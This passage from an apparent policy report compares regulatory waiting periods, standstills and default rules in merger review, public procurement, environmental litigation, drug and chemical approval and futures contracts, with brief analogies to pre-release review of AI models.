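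Companies that receive a second request often sign a timing agreement, in which they promise not to close the merger for a set period after complying. The FTC's 2018 model agreement sets that period at 60 to 90 days instead of the statutory 30. Companies sign because an agency that runs out of time may sue on the evidence it has, while a few more weeks of talks may produce a settlement.

The 30-day limits are therefore a poor guide to how long a difficult review takes. But they strengthen the companies' position, because the agency has to ask them for more time and give them a reason to agree rather than go to court. An FTC guide for journalists, *Reporter Resources*, explains that the law keeps the process confidential, so outsiders see little of this bargaining.

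### How much delay, and for how many deals?

Most American deals clear review quickly. In the 1990s, well over half received early permission to close, usually about 15 days into the wait. In fiscal year 2023, according to the agencies' annual report, companies reported 1,805 deals. About 2% received a second request, and the agencies challenged 28, including deals the companies dropped or changed after officials objected. For every deal that officials challenged, more than 60 had to wait under the Act, but most waited a month or less.

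Few mergers face long delays. The FTC took almost a year to investigate Time Warner's purchase of Turner Broadcasting in the 1990s, and the law firm Dechert, which tracks major US merger investigations, has found that recent ones take about as long on average.

Baer's best example of what the wait achieves is a gas deal that resembled El Paso's. In 1995, Questar, the only company transporting gas to Salt Lake City, tried to buy half of Kern River, its only likely competitor. FTC staff found that the threat of competition was already lowering prices there. The FTC authorized a request for an injunction, and the companies dropped the deal within months. Baer chose this example to defend a program he helped run, but the comparison is fair because both cases involved the same industry and a similar threat to competition.

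The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) argued that the FTC's changes to merger review that year added so much cost, delay and uncertainty that they amounted to a tax on all mergers, harmful or not. Among other changes, the FTC stopped routinely letting companies complete a merger before the waiting period ended, and it didn't resume the practice until 2025. For a harmless deal, this could double the wait from two weeks to a month.

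The other complaint is that an agency able to hold up a deal can extract concessions it couldn't win in court. Baer called this concern largely overstated, and noted that in 20 years only one dispute over whether a company had complied with a second request had reached a federal court. That is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company in a hurry might hand over documents even when the request is unreasonable, since going to court would take longer.

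The low challenge rate is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the wait applies to too many mergers, or that companies no longer propose the mergers they expect officials to stop. The filings don't show which is true, because they cover only mergers that companies proposed.

### The European standstill

The EU has a stricter rule. Article 7 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) bars companies from carrying out a merger covered by the regulation until they have notified the European Commission and the Commission has cleared it. There are narrow exceptions, including one that lets the buyer in a public takeover bid acquire the shares but generally not vote with them.

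The first phase of review lasts 25 working days from the day after a complete notification arrives, or 35 if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, which remedies and agreed extensions can lengthen to 125, or about six months. The Commission can pause the deadline if the companies fail to supply information it needs. Companies also often discuss a deal with officials for months before formally notifying it, and that time doesn't count toward the deadlines.

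If the Commission misses its deadline, the regulation treats the merger as approved. Both systems therefore favor the companies when the reviewer is late, but they differ in who has to go to court when the reviewer objects in time.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First wait | 30 days, or 15 for some deals | 25 working days, or 35 |
| Longer review | Until the companies comply with the second request, then typically 30 days | 90 working days, or up to 125 |
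| How the reviewer stops a deal | Asks a judge for an injunction | Prohibits the deal itself; the companies can appeal |
| If the deadline passes | The companies can close, but the agencies can sue later | The merger counts as approved |
| Maximum fine for closing early | $53,088 a day in 2025 | 10% of worldwide annual turnover |

### Fines for closing early

Lawyers call it gun jumping when companies merge, or start acting as one company, before the wait ends. Waiting has little point if the buyer is already making the other company's decisions. The largest American penalty for gun jumping came in January 2025, when three oil producers agreed to pay about $5.6 million. Two of them, XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, had arranged in 2021 to buy the third, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. The Oil & Gas Journal's *US FTC slaps fine on oil producers for gun-jumping deal* reports that, according to the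 FTC's complaint, EP let the buyers take over important parts of its daily operations almost immediately, before the deal had closed.

The penalty was about 0.4% of the deal's price and came more than three years after the violation. The legal maximum is also modest. It was $51,744 a day at the time of the settlement, according to Today's General Counsel's *Record $5.6M Penalty For HSR Act Violations in Verdun Oil Acquisition* (2025), and rose to $53,088 later that month. At the higher rate, a year of illegal ownership would cost about $19 million. El Paso's estimated $10 million a year would be worth roughly $100 million today, so a fine of that size would hardly have discouraged it. For large deals, the stronger deterrent is probably the risk that a court will order the buyer to undo the purchase.

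European fines can be much larger because they depend on the company's turnover. In 2018 the Commission fined the telecommunications group Altice €124.5 million for interfering in PT Portugal's business before it had permission to buy the company. EU courts later reduced the fine to about €115 million. It was the largest fine of its kind until the Commission fined Illumina in 2023.

### Illumina and GRAIL

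Illumina, an American company, makes machines that read DNA. It founded GRAIL, which develops blood tests to detect cancer early, and later spun it off as a separate company. In September 2020, Illumina announced that it would buy GRAIL back. GRAIL's competitors also needed such machines, and officials feared that Illumina would favor GRAIL over them.

GRAIL had no revenue, so the deal fell below the turnover thresholds for notification in Europe. After receiving a complaint, the Commission still invited member states to refer the deal to it. France did so, five other countries joined, and the Commission accepted the case in April 2021. Within days, Illumina challenged the Commission's power to review the deal in court, but it notified the merger in June, as the Commission required. The in-depth review began on July 22.

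The FTC was challenging the same deal in the United States. In May 2021 it withdrew its request for an injunction because the European standstill already barred the companies from closing. Illumina closed anyway on August 18. It said that no legal obstacle remained in the United States, according to Reuters' *Illumina closes $7.1 billion deal for cancer test maker Grail* (2021), and that it would keep GRAIL separate during the European review. It said it closed because the Commission would probably not decide until after the merger agreement had expired.

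The Commission, however, found that Illumina had weighed a possible fine against the $300 million it would owe GRAIL if the deal failed, according to JD Supra. MoginRubin's *Illumina and GRAIL Violated European Merger Law* reports that the Commission also found Illumina had considered the profits it might make even if it later had to sell GRAIL. The eventual fine was about $480 million. If Illumina had foreseen that figure and compared only the fine with the $300 million fee, closing the deal would have looked cheaper as long as it put the chance of the fine below about 62%.

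On October 29, 72 days after the merger closed, the Commission ordered the companies to stay separate. The European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) describes the order's terms. The companies could share almost no confidential information, Illumina had to keep GRAIL in business without favoring it over its competitors, and GRAIL had to prepare for a possible sale. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022. In July 2023 it fined Illumina about €432 million, the maximum of 10% of turnover, and GRAIL a symbolic €1,000. That October it ordered Illumina to dispose of GRAIL.

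The FTC had also ordered Illumina to sell GRAIL in April 2023. That December, an appeals court sent the order back because of a legal error but agreed there was substantial evidence of harm to competition. Two days later, Illumina announced that it would give up GRAIL. It completed the spin-off on June 24, 2024, keeping 14.5% of the shares.

Ten weeks later, Illumina won its original case. The EU's highest court ruled that the Commission can't accept a merger referred by countries whose own merger laws give them no power to review it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), companies must be able to work out easily whether their deal needs review and by whom. Three days later, the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the order to dispose of GRAIL and the fine.

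The ruling saved Illumina a great deal of money but couldn't return GRAIL to the company. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024) observed that the ruling may have come too late for the deal. Illumina had filed its challenge more than three years earlier, and in this case the court's delay made the company's victory largely moot.

### Why most companies wait

JD Supra describes Illumina's closing as the only time that merging companies have deliberately completed a deal during an in-depth European review. Such closings are rare partly because a merger needs the cooperation of many people besides the buyer's managers. Banks have to lend, the seller has to hand over the company, and the contract usually lets both sides refuse to close until officials have cleared the deal. Closing is also public and has a date, so officials can show that it happened too early without first proving that the merger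 does harm.

The expected length of the wait also matters. An American company that has to wait 30 days gains little by breaking the law, since it will probably be free to close a month later. Illumina expected to lose the deal if it waited, and the Commission could not have imposed a larger fine because it had already used the legal maximum. Reviewers can reduce the temptation to close early by finishing sooner, and companies can write contracts that allow enough time for the review.

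The order to keep the companies separate provided some protection after the standstill had failed. GRAIL was independent again less than three years after the closing, compared with 17 years for El Paso's pipeline company. But GRAIL was unusually easy to separate, because it had its own product and Illumina had promised from the first day to keep it apart. A less careful buyer could have spent the ten weeks before the order combining the two businesses and learning GRAIL's plans.

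Uncertainty about whether the standstill applied decided the case. Clear thresholds solve that problem, but they exempt smaller deals. Congress raised the main American threshold from $15 million to $50 million in 2001. The economist Thomas Wollmann later found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group increased. The agencies could still have sued over any of these mergers, but companies no longer had to notify them.

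## What happens when a contract is signed or a project built before a challenge is heard?

Illumina could still divest GRAIL three years after buying it, but signing a public contract or finishing a dam can end a dispute, because a court may have no useful order left to make. To prevent hasty signatures, lawmakers have made authorities wait before signing contracts, but they have mostly left judges to decide whether construction must wait.

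### Signing before the losers can object

In 1996, Austria's transport ministry invited bids for an electronic data system for its motorways. On September 5 it chose Kapsch's bid and signed the contract the same day. The other bidders learned of it from the press. Under Austrian law at the time, the review office could overturn the choice of winner only before the contract was awarded. After that, it could only find that the ministry had broken the rules, which might help a losing bidder claim damages. Because the ministry signed as soon as it chose, the losing bidders had no chance to stop the contract.

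The case, known as *Alcatel* after one of the losing bidders, went to the EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice. Its adviser, Advocate General Jean Mischo, thought it was against EU law to deny losing bidders any way to get the choice of winner annulled, according to a press release from the court (1999). The court agreed that October, and held that countries must let losers challenge the choice before the contract exists, even if they could claim damages afterwards. In 2004, in a case the Commission brought against Austria, the court added that authorities must tell the losers the result and leave a reasonable time before signing.

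Damages are a poor substitute for a fair competition. A losing bidder may struggle to prove that it would have won. If it succeeds, the public pays for both the damages and a contract that may have gone to the wrong company.

Some authorities kept signing contracts quickly, a practice the Commission called the "race to signature", as the legal news site Out-Law explained when the Commission proposed new rules in 2006. The preamble to *Directive 2007/66/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) says that authorities sometimes rushed to sign to make a disputed award irreversible. This is unusually direct evidence of deliberate pre-emption, of a kind missing from the record of AI releases.

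### The European standstill

The directive forbids an authority from signing the contract for at least 10 days after it sends losing bidders its decision electronically. If it uses ordinary mail, the minimum is 15 days from sending or 10 from receipt. The notice must summarize the reasons for the decision and state exactly how long this standstill lasts, so that losing bidders can judge whether a challenge is worthwhile.

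A challenge to the award then automatically suspends the signing. Suppose an authority emails its decision on March 1. It can sign on March 12 if nobody objects. If a losing bidder applies to an independent review body on March 10, the authority can't sign until that body rules on either temporary measures or the whole case. The 10 days only have to be long enough for a bidder to decide whether to object, because the suspension gives the review body its own time, even if the application arrives on the last afternoon.

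Countries can waive the standstill in some cases, including when only one bidder remains or when extreme urgency allows an authority to skip the usual public notice. They can also let the body reviewing a challenge refuse temporary measures that would do more harm than good.

If an authority signs a contract too early, a review body can declare it ineffective, which means the parties can no longer enforce it. This applies if the early signature deprived the challenger of its chance to object and another breach of procurement rules affected its chances of winning. It also applies to illegal direct awards, in which an authority awards a contract without the public notice the law requires. The European Commission (2006) had complained that the older rules could neither prevent such awards nor correct them effectively.

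A review body can leave an illegal contract in place for overriding reasons of general interest, but it must then fine the authority or shorten the contract. The costs of delay, of a new competition or of changing contractors don't count as such reasons. Otherwise, an authority could sign early, let the contractor start work, and then argue that stopping would cost too much. But countries can bar challenges to the contract six months after it is signed, so an authority that avoids a challenge for that long may keep its contract.

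The directive also abolished an older conciliation procedure. Companies had hardly used it, partly because it could not itself produce a binding order in time to prevent an illegal contract.

In January 2017 the Commission published an evaluation concluding that the rules generally met their objectives, though it couldn't quantify the costs and benefits. It proposed no amendments. The evaluation is moderately good evidence that a short standstill is workable, but weaker evidence of how many bad awards the standstill prevented, because countries did not collect comparable data.

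### The American stay

US agencies can award a contract without a general waiting period, but work must stop if a losing bidder objects quickly enough. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. If the protest comes before the award, the agency generally can't award the contract until the case is resolved. After the award, the contractor must stop work if GAO notifies the agency of the protest within 10 days of the award or five days of a required debriefing (in which the agency explains its choice), whichever is later. GAO has 100 days to decide.

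An agency can override the stay after an award if a senior procurement official finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances don't permit waiting, or that continuing is in the best interests of the United States. Before an award, only the urgency ground is available. The official works for the agency whose decision is under challenge, and so has an incentive to find urgency. A bidder can contest the override in the Court of Federal Claims, but has to do so while the contractor is working.

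GAO's fiscal year runs from October to September. The figures for the last two years come from GAO (2025) and from Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026):

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 1,688 | 1,587 |
| Decided on the merits | 380 | 412 |
| Protests upheld | 53 (14%) | 43 (10%) |
| Cases in which the protester got some relief | 52% | About 50% |

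The 10% rate in 2026 is the lowest in annual reports going back to 2001. But about half of protesters still got some relief, mostly because agencies chose to correct a problem before GAO ruled. The stay probably encourages this, since an agency that can't proceed with its contract has a reason to settle. It is hard to tell how much, because agencies don't have to report why they settled, and some may have done so to end the delay even though their original decision was sound.

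GAO can meet its 100-day deadline partly because it can extend the deadline when the government shuts down. A shutdown stopped its work for 43 days in the fall of 2025, when it had 249 open cases, and GAO extended deadlines by one day for each day it was closed. A contract under a stay could therefore have waited up to 143 days unless the agency overrode the stay.

GAO bid protests fell 39% between 2016 and fiscal 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*. Some bidders seem to be going directly to the Court of Federal Claims, where they have to persuade a judge to stop the work because no automatic stay applies.

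### A protest that came too late for a stay

An Air Force contract for portable satellite terminals shows how much the filing window matters. The Air Force told bidders that their terminals must already have a certain military certification. ATP Gov bid about $300 million for the contract with a certified terminal. iGov bid about $180 million with a terminal that needed modification and a new certification, and the Air Force chose iGov.

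ATP protested, but not within five days of its debriefing, so no automatic stay applied and iGov kept working. In December 2024, GAO upheld the protest and recommended that the Air Force either evaluate the bids again under the stated rule or change the rule and invite new bids. The Air Force didn't claim that GAO had erred, but it refused to reopen the competition because of the cost, the delay and the effect on national security. GAO said this left ATP with "no effective relief", and that the Air Force had made the problem worse by letting iGov work for more than another month before asking GAO to change the remedy.

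Price may also have influenced the refusal. A new evaluation would probably have led the Air Force to buy ATP's terminal, which cost about $120 million more and had fewer of the optional features the Air Force wanted. ATP replied that it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known that certification could come later. Although its complaint was correct, ATP lost the chance to compete on those terms.

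This was the only refusal that GAO reported in fiscal 2025 and 2026, when it upheld 96 protests. Agencies usually follow GAO's recommendations even though they aren't binding, so a reviewer that can't issue orders can still be effective if the contract is on hold during the review.

The reviewer can also be wrong. *Judge Criticizes GAO In Army Corps Bid Protest* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that a GAO decision led the Army Corps of Engineers to take a construction contract away from the winning bidder, and that the chief judge of the Court of Federal Claims then strongly criticized the decision.

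### Environmental review of construction

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes US federal agencies study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. If the effects could be significant, the agency writes an environmental impact statement that compares the project with alternatives. The agency has to make an informed decision and let the public see the information, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful option.

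Opponents can sue over an inadequate statement, but they need an injunction to stop construction. A judge will usually refuse a preliminary injunction if the opponents seem likely to lose, and the agency can then finish building while the case continues. In *Bayou Liberty Association v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2000), opponents challenged the Corps' permit for a shopping complex in Louisiana. A federal appeals court dismissed the case as moot because the developer had completed the complex.

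### When courts still hear the case

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has been more willing to continue hearing such cases. In the 1970s, the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, planned a 41-mile power line across farmland in Washington State, at an estimated cost of $14.4 million. The farmers preferred a 51-mile route, mostly over grazing land, that would cost $17.2 million, and they sued in 1976. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Columbia Basin Land Protection Association v. Kleppe* (1976), they had clearly shown that the line would do them irreparable harm. The judge still refused to halt the project because he thought they would probably lose.

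When the Ninth Circuit decided *Columbia Basin Land Protection Association v. Schlesinger* (1981), all 191 towers of the disputed power line were standing and the line had been running since 1978. The majority heard the case anyway, reasoning in a footnote that an agency could otherwise ignore the law, build before the case reached court and then "hide behind the mootness doctrine". Judge Karlton dissented, arguing that the finished line made the case moot and that courts have no power to give advisory opinions.

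The majority's argument about incentives is persuasive, but a court also needs a remedy that still makes sense. The farmers lost, so the court never had to say whether it would order a working power line taken down to correct a paperwork error. Washington State, which had joined the case, won a ruling that could still affect the finished line. The court held that Bonneville had to meet the state's standards for siting power lines and give state officials the information to check whether it had.

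*Cantrell v. City of Long Beach* (2001) better illustrates what a late remedy might be. Birdwatchers challenged the Navy's environmental study for the disposal of a California naval station, which the city wanted to turn into a container terminal. By the time of the appeal, the buildings and the birds' habitat were gone. The Ninth Circuit held that the case was not moot, because the Navy could be made to reconsider its plan and make up for some of the damage, for instance by creating new nesting areas. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Friends of the Payette v. Horseshoe Bend Hydroelectric Co* (1993), the same court found in a 1993 dam case that a judge had wrongly treated one issue as moot, but it let the Army Corps of Engineers' decision stand.

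The Ninth Circuit's approach therefore keeps a case open more reliably than it restores what the challengers wanted to protect. A new nesting area is worth having, but it doesn't restore the old habitat, and the birds may not use it.

### Commitments form before construction ends

A project can become hard to stop well before construction is finished. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), environmentalists tried to halt work on a cargo port at Sears Island, Maine. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the court's opinion that the harm from a skipped or faulty review is the added risk to the environment when officials choose without knowing the consequences. If a court later orders a proper study, the officials may technically be free to change their minds, but by then they have made plans, spent money and gained allies who want the project. Breyer called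 this the difficulty of stopping a "bureaucratic steam roller", and also mentioned people's reluctance to tear down what is already built.

Breyer's court told the trial judge to reconsider an injunction with this in mind. The judge then granted one, and the state eventually abandoned the port. Breyer's account is about psychology and institutions and includes no measurements, but it matches ATP's experience. ATP's competitor had been working for only a few months when the Air Force decided that changing course would cost too much.

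The Supreme Court has since made such injunctions harder to get. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, it gave great weight to the Navy's need for realistic training and held that challengers must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. To get an injunction, challengers therefore need evidence that they may not have yet, particularly if their complaint is that the agency failed to gather it.

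### Two exceptions to mootness

American courts recognize exceptions to mootness that keep some defendants from escaping judgment through timing. One covers voluntary cessation, in which a defendant stops the disputed conduct after being sued and then asks the court to dismiss the case. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a South Carolina company had exceeded its limits for releasing mercury into a river. It later complied with the limits and then closed the plant. The Supreme Court held that these changes would make the case moot only if it was absolutely clear that the violations could not reasonably be expected to happen again.

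The exception makes sense for conduct that a defendant can easily resume. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that withdraws a hosted AI model when a reviewer starts asking questions but could restore it the following week. The exception does not help people who object to a single completed act, such as the farmers with towers on their land.

The other exception is for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged act must end too soon for the courts to finish the case, and the same challenger must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again. *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) applied this exception to a public contract. A veteran-owned company argued that the Department of Veterans Affairs should have given veteran-owned businesses priority when it bought an emergency notification service. GAO agreed with the company, but the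 department declined to follow its recommendation. The contractor finished the work before the case reached the Supreme Court.

The justices decided the case even though the contract was already complete, because contracts of less than two years would usually end before the courts could finish reviewing them and the company was likely to bid again. They ruled unanimously for Kingdomware, which didn't get the completed contract, but the department had to follow the rule in later ones. Likewise, a late review of an AI model can still matter for the next model.

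### The 2025 changes to environmental review

In 2025, the Supreme Court made it harder to delay projects by suing under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an environmental study should cover. It also said that a flaw in the study doesn't necessarily require a court to cancel the project's approval. Challenges are now harder to win, and a successful one may be less likely to stop a project, even if construction hasn't started.

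The White House's Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its regulations, which had applied across the government for decades. They had generally made an agency wait 30 days after publishing a final impact statement before deciding on a project. Until the agency decided, they had also restricted work that would harm the environment or rule out alternatives. Any such protection now has to come from individual agencies' procedures. Congress also let project sponsors pay for faster reviews. Supporters of these changes argue that lawsuits over minor omissions had delayed useful projects for years, harming everyone who would have used the railway or the power line.

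### Waiting for a challenge or making everyone wait

The EU's 10-day standstill applies to most contracts under the directive whether or not anyone objects, much as the merger waiting period applies even to harmless deals. The American stay after an award affects only contracts that someone challenges in time. RAND, a research organization, found in 2018 that bidders had protested fewer than 0.3% of Defense Department contracts.

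Suppose a government awards 1,000 contracts a year. A 10-day standstill on every contract would add 10,000 days of delay in total, while a 100-day stay on only the 1% that bidders challenge would add 1,000. The totals would be equal if bidders challenged 10% of contracts. The share challenged could be much higher for advanced AI models, because few are released each year and many people worry about them. A stay that anyone could trigger might then delay nearly every release, and for longer than a short standstill would.

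A stay also needs a challenger with a reason to act and enough information to act quickly. Losing bidders have both, because they want the contract and the agency has to tell them why they lost. An AI release has no losing bidder, so an outside tester could be the challenger, but only if it has had access to the model and has a right to object.

Timing matters even more when nobody can pause an act once it has happened. A contractor that stops work in the second week has usually done little that the agency can't reverse, so the American stay can safely begin after the award. A stay that began the day after a developer published a model's weights would come too late. The European order of events suits that kind of release better, because the authority announces its decision and then waits, which leaves time for a challenge before the contract is signed.

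## What happens when the deadline passes and the reviewer has not decided?

A standstill protects a review only until the deadline. If the reviewer has not decided by then, the product can go ahead under default approval, as mergers do in the EU, but stays off the market under default prohibition.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications, five of them for dangerous products, and finishes only 60 reviews before the deadline. If the 40 unfinished applications are typical, two are for dangerous products and 38 are for harmless ones. Default approval would release the two dangerous products, while default prohibition would delay the 38 harmless ones. Prohibition is the better rule if releasing one dangerous product does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying one harmless product. The regulator could make default approval safer by reviewing the most worrying applications first, so that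 fewer dangerous products are left unreviewed at the deadline.

The US Congress replaced default approval with default prohibition for drugs in 1962 and for industrial chemicals in 2016, but in 2000 it let exchanges start trading new financial contracts without waiting for approval.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. An application took effect 60 days after filing unless the FDA acted. The agency could extend that to at most 180 days, or refuse the application after offering the company a hearing. Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a medical officer in 1960, remembered at least one drug reaching the market because the 60 days had run out, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth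 Defects*.

On September 12, 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany since 1957. Many pregnant women there took it for morning sickness. Warsh (2018) explains that the application looked routine because Merrell had included glowing reports from Europe. The FDA gave it to Kelsey, its newest medical officer, as only her second application. In a passage of her autobiography quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she wrote that her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

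Kelsey found the evidence thin, with too few reports from doctors and many that were closer to testimonials than to research. On November 10, about a day before the deadline, she wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete, listing gaps in the animal studies, the human studies and the evidence on long-term safety. She had neither approved nor rejected the application, so a new 60-day period began. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes this as a loophole. Merrell had to keep looking for evidence that the drug was safe, without Kelsey having to prove that it was dangerous.

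Kelsey kept asking for evidence, and the clock restarted several times, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). In December 1960, the British Medical Journal published reports of painful nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, and Kelsey later asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell's representatives phoned her repeatedly, complained to her superiors and called her criticism "slightly libelous", according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Thalidomide came off the market in Germany in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its American application four months later.

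If Kelsey had let the first deadline pass, Americans could have bought thalidomide about a year before the German withdrawal. Even the longest postponement the law allowed would have ended in March 1961. The outcome depended on a reviewer willing to use the loophole repeatedly, and on luck, because Kelsey was too new to have a backlog. A reviewer with 30 other applications might have missed the deadline or the gaps in the evidence.

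### The drug that doctors were already handing out

Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but doctors still gave it to patients. The 1938 law let companies send new drugs to qualified experts for investigation without the FDA's permission. While the application was pending, Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. Many of the doctors kept poor records, so officials later had trouble tracing the tablets. At least 17 children with thalidomide injuries were born in the United States, some of them to women who had obtained the drug abroad.

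On this scale, the investigation closely resembled marketing. The FDA's power to delay a sale did little for patients whose doctors already had free samples. A deployment hold for AI would have the same weakness if a developer could avoid it by calling a wide release a test.

The law changed soon after the story became public in the summer of 1962. Under that year's Kefauver-Harris Amendments, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the company has to show that the drug is both safe and effective. The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing on whether it can be approved. If the agency misses that deadline, the drug stays off the market. The same is true if it misses the target dates for reviews that come with the fees companies now pay.

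The FDA's current rules set a different default for human trials of investigational drugs. A company must send the FDA its trial plan and existing safety data. The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives these unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or stops one already under way. After a hold, the FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days of receiving a complete answer to its objections, but even if it misses that deadline, the trial can't proceed until the agency agrees.

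Treating trials and sales differently is reasonable. A trial gives the drug to a limited number of people under supervision, and the FDA knows who is running it and can stop it. Once a drug is on sale, many more people take it with much less supervision, so an unfinished review is a greater risk.

Default prohibition also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a good drug, but these victims are harder to identify and rarely appear in newspaper stories about the FDA. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market. His estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the default rule, because the same law required proof that drugs worked, and drug companies were introducing fewer new products in other countries too.

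### New chemicals after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applied default approval to new industrial chemicals. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days, but if it had not acted by the deadline, the company could start production. Companies didn't have to run safety tests before giving notice, and most notices contained no test data, so the EPA often had to decide whether to object to chemicals it knew very little about.

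In 2016 Congress kept the 90-day deadline but required the EPA to make a finding on a chemical's risk before anyone could manufacture it. A missed deadline no longer allows manufacturing to begin. The EPA generally has to refund the company's fee, but it must still finish the review.

The EPA typically met its 90-day statutory deadline less than 10% of the time for reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022, according to GAO, the congressional audit agency. The audit covered 1,163 reviews, according to the National Law Review, and between 53% and 90% of them took at least 181 days, more than twice the limit.

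In a later count by the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, 357 of the 379 new chemicals under EPA review on February 9, 2024, or 94%, were past the 90-day limit (WTOP's industry-sponsored article *Chemical industry calls for congressional action*, 2024). A list of pending reviews overrepresents slow ones because the quick ones have already left it. GAO's similar figure has roughly the opposite problem because it leaves out reviews still unfinished in 2022. Both counts show serious delay, so neither problem changes the conclusion much.

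The EPA blamed the delay on a shortage of staff and money, while the GAO, in a January 2025 report, faulted the lack of a standardized review process, according to *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025). Michal Freedhoff, then the EPA official in charge of chemical safety, replied that even "robust strategic plans" would be useless without enough resources, Manufacturing Dive reported. Both explanations could be right, since an agency with too few scientists has particular reason to use them efficiently.

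Before the law changed in 2016, a shortage of reviewers let companies make chemicals that nobody had examined properly. Now a shortage delays new chemicals, and customers keep using older products, some of which may be more dangerous. About 60,000 chemicals were already in use when the original law took effect, and they stayed on the market without this kind of review.

Barring a product until reviewers decide also doesn't free them from pressure to approve it. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees in environmental agencies, alleges that EPA managers have altered risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reports the allegation alongside the industry's complaints about the backlog. If the group is right, managers who want to shorten a long queue can weaken reviews even when no chemical is approved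 automatically.

### Listed the next business day

Until 2000, a US futures exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, before it listed a new contract. Now an exchange can certify that the contract complies with the law and list it on the next business day, as the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains. The contract can start trading before anyone at the agency has studied it.

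The old system required each contract to serve an economic purpose, such as helping farmers protect themselves against falling prices. The CFTC says it never blocked a contract for lacking one. In 1976, one of its advisory committees argued against requiring exchanges to prove such a purpose, partly because a contract that nobody trades usually does no harm. That is a good argument for allowing a contract on something dull, like barge freight rates, but it is much weaker when critics object to a contract as a form of gambling, since the harm then grows as more people trade it.

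In 2010, Congress added a partial check on event contracts, which typically pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. The CFTC can ban an event contract that involves gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or illegal activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The review can last 90 days, or longer if the exchange agrees. Under a 2011 rule, the CFTC must ask the exchange to suspend the contract during the review, but the exchange can refuse.

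By June 2026, the CFTC had used this power only twice, to ban contracts in 2012 and 2023. The second ban covered contracts that the prediction market Kalshi had proposed on which party would control Congress. A federal judge overturned it in September 2024, and the CFTC dropped its appeal the following May, according to City Journal's *The Coming Supreme Court Showdown Over Prediction Markets*. Kalshi had lost about a year of trading to a ban that the judge found unlawful, so listing a contract before the review would have looked more attractive afterward.

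### The Super Bowl came before the deadline

On December 19, 2024, the exchange owned by Crypto.com certified two sports contracts, one on who would win a championship such as the Super Bowl and the other on which city would hold a celebration for the winner. Trading began on December 23, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Reviews Crypto.com Super Bowl Contracts, Seeks Pause* (2025). On January 14, the CFTC (2025) announced a review and asked the exchange to suspend the contracts.

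The review could last until April 14, 90 days after the date of the CFTC's letter, but the Super Bowl was on February 9. Crypto.com refused to suspend trading. In a statement quoted in Legal Sports Report's *Crypto.com Rejects CFTC Request To Halt Sports Trading*, the company complained that the CFTC's departing leaders should have left the decision to their successors.

Kalshi listed a Super Bowl contract in January. In early February the CFTC asked Kalshi and Crypto.com to explain how their contracts complied with the rules, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto.com, Kalshi's Super Bowl Wagers Probed by US Regulator* (2025). The contracts were still trading when the game began. The CFTC could no longer decide whether to allow trading on that game, so that part of its review was moot with two months left to run. The review didn't lead to a ban on later contracts either.

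A day before the review opened, Bloomberg Law's *Super Bowl Bets on Crypto.com Poised for CFTC Review of Legality* (2025) reported that the CFTC lacked the power to halt trading immediately. That was true of the 90-day review, but the agency can also open a proceeding on whether an exchange's certification was false and stay the listing until the proceeding ends. Representative Dina Titus later wrote to the CFTC, asking it to stay sports contracts and examine whether Kalshi had made false claims in its certification. The CFTC let the contracts continue. The default rule gave the companies an advantage, but the agency also chose not to use its power to stay the contracts.

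### Has the market grown too large to review?

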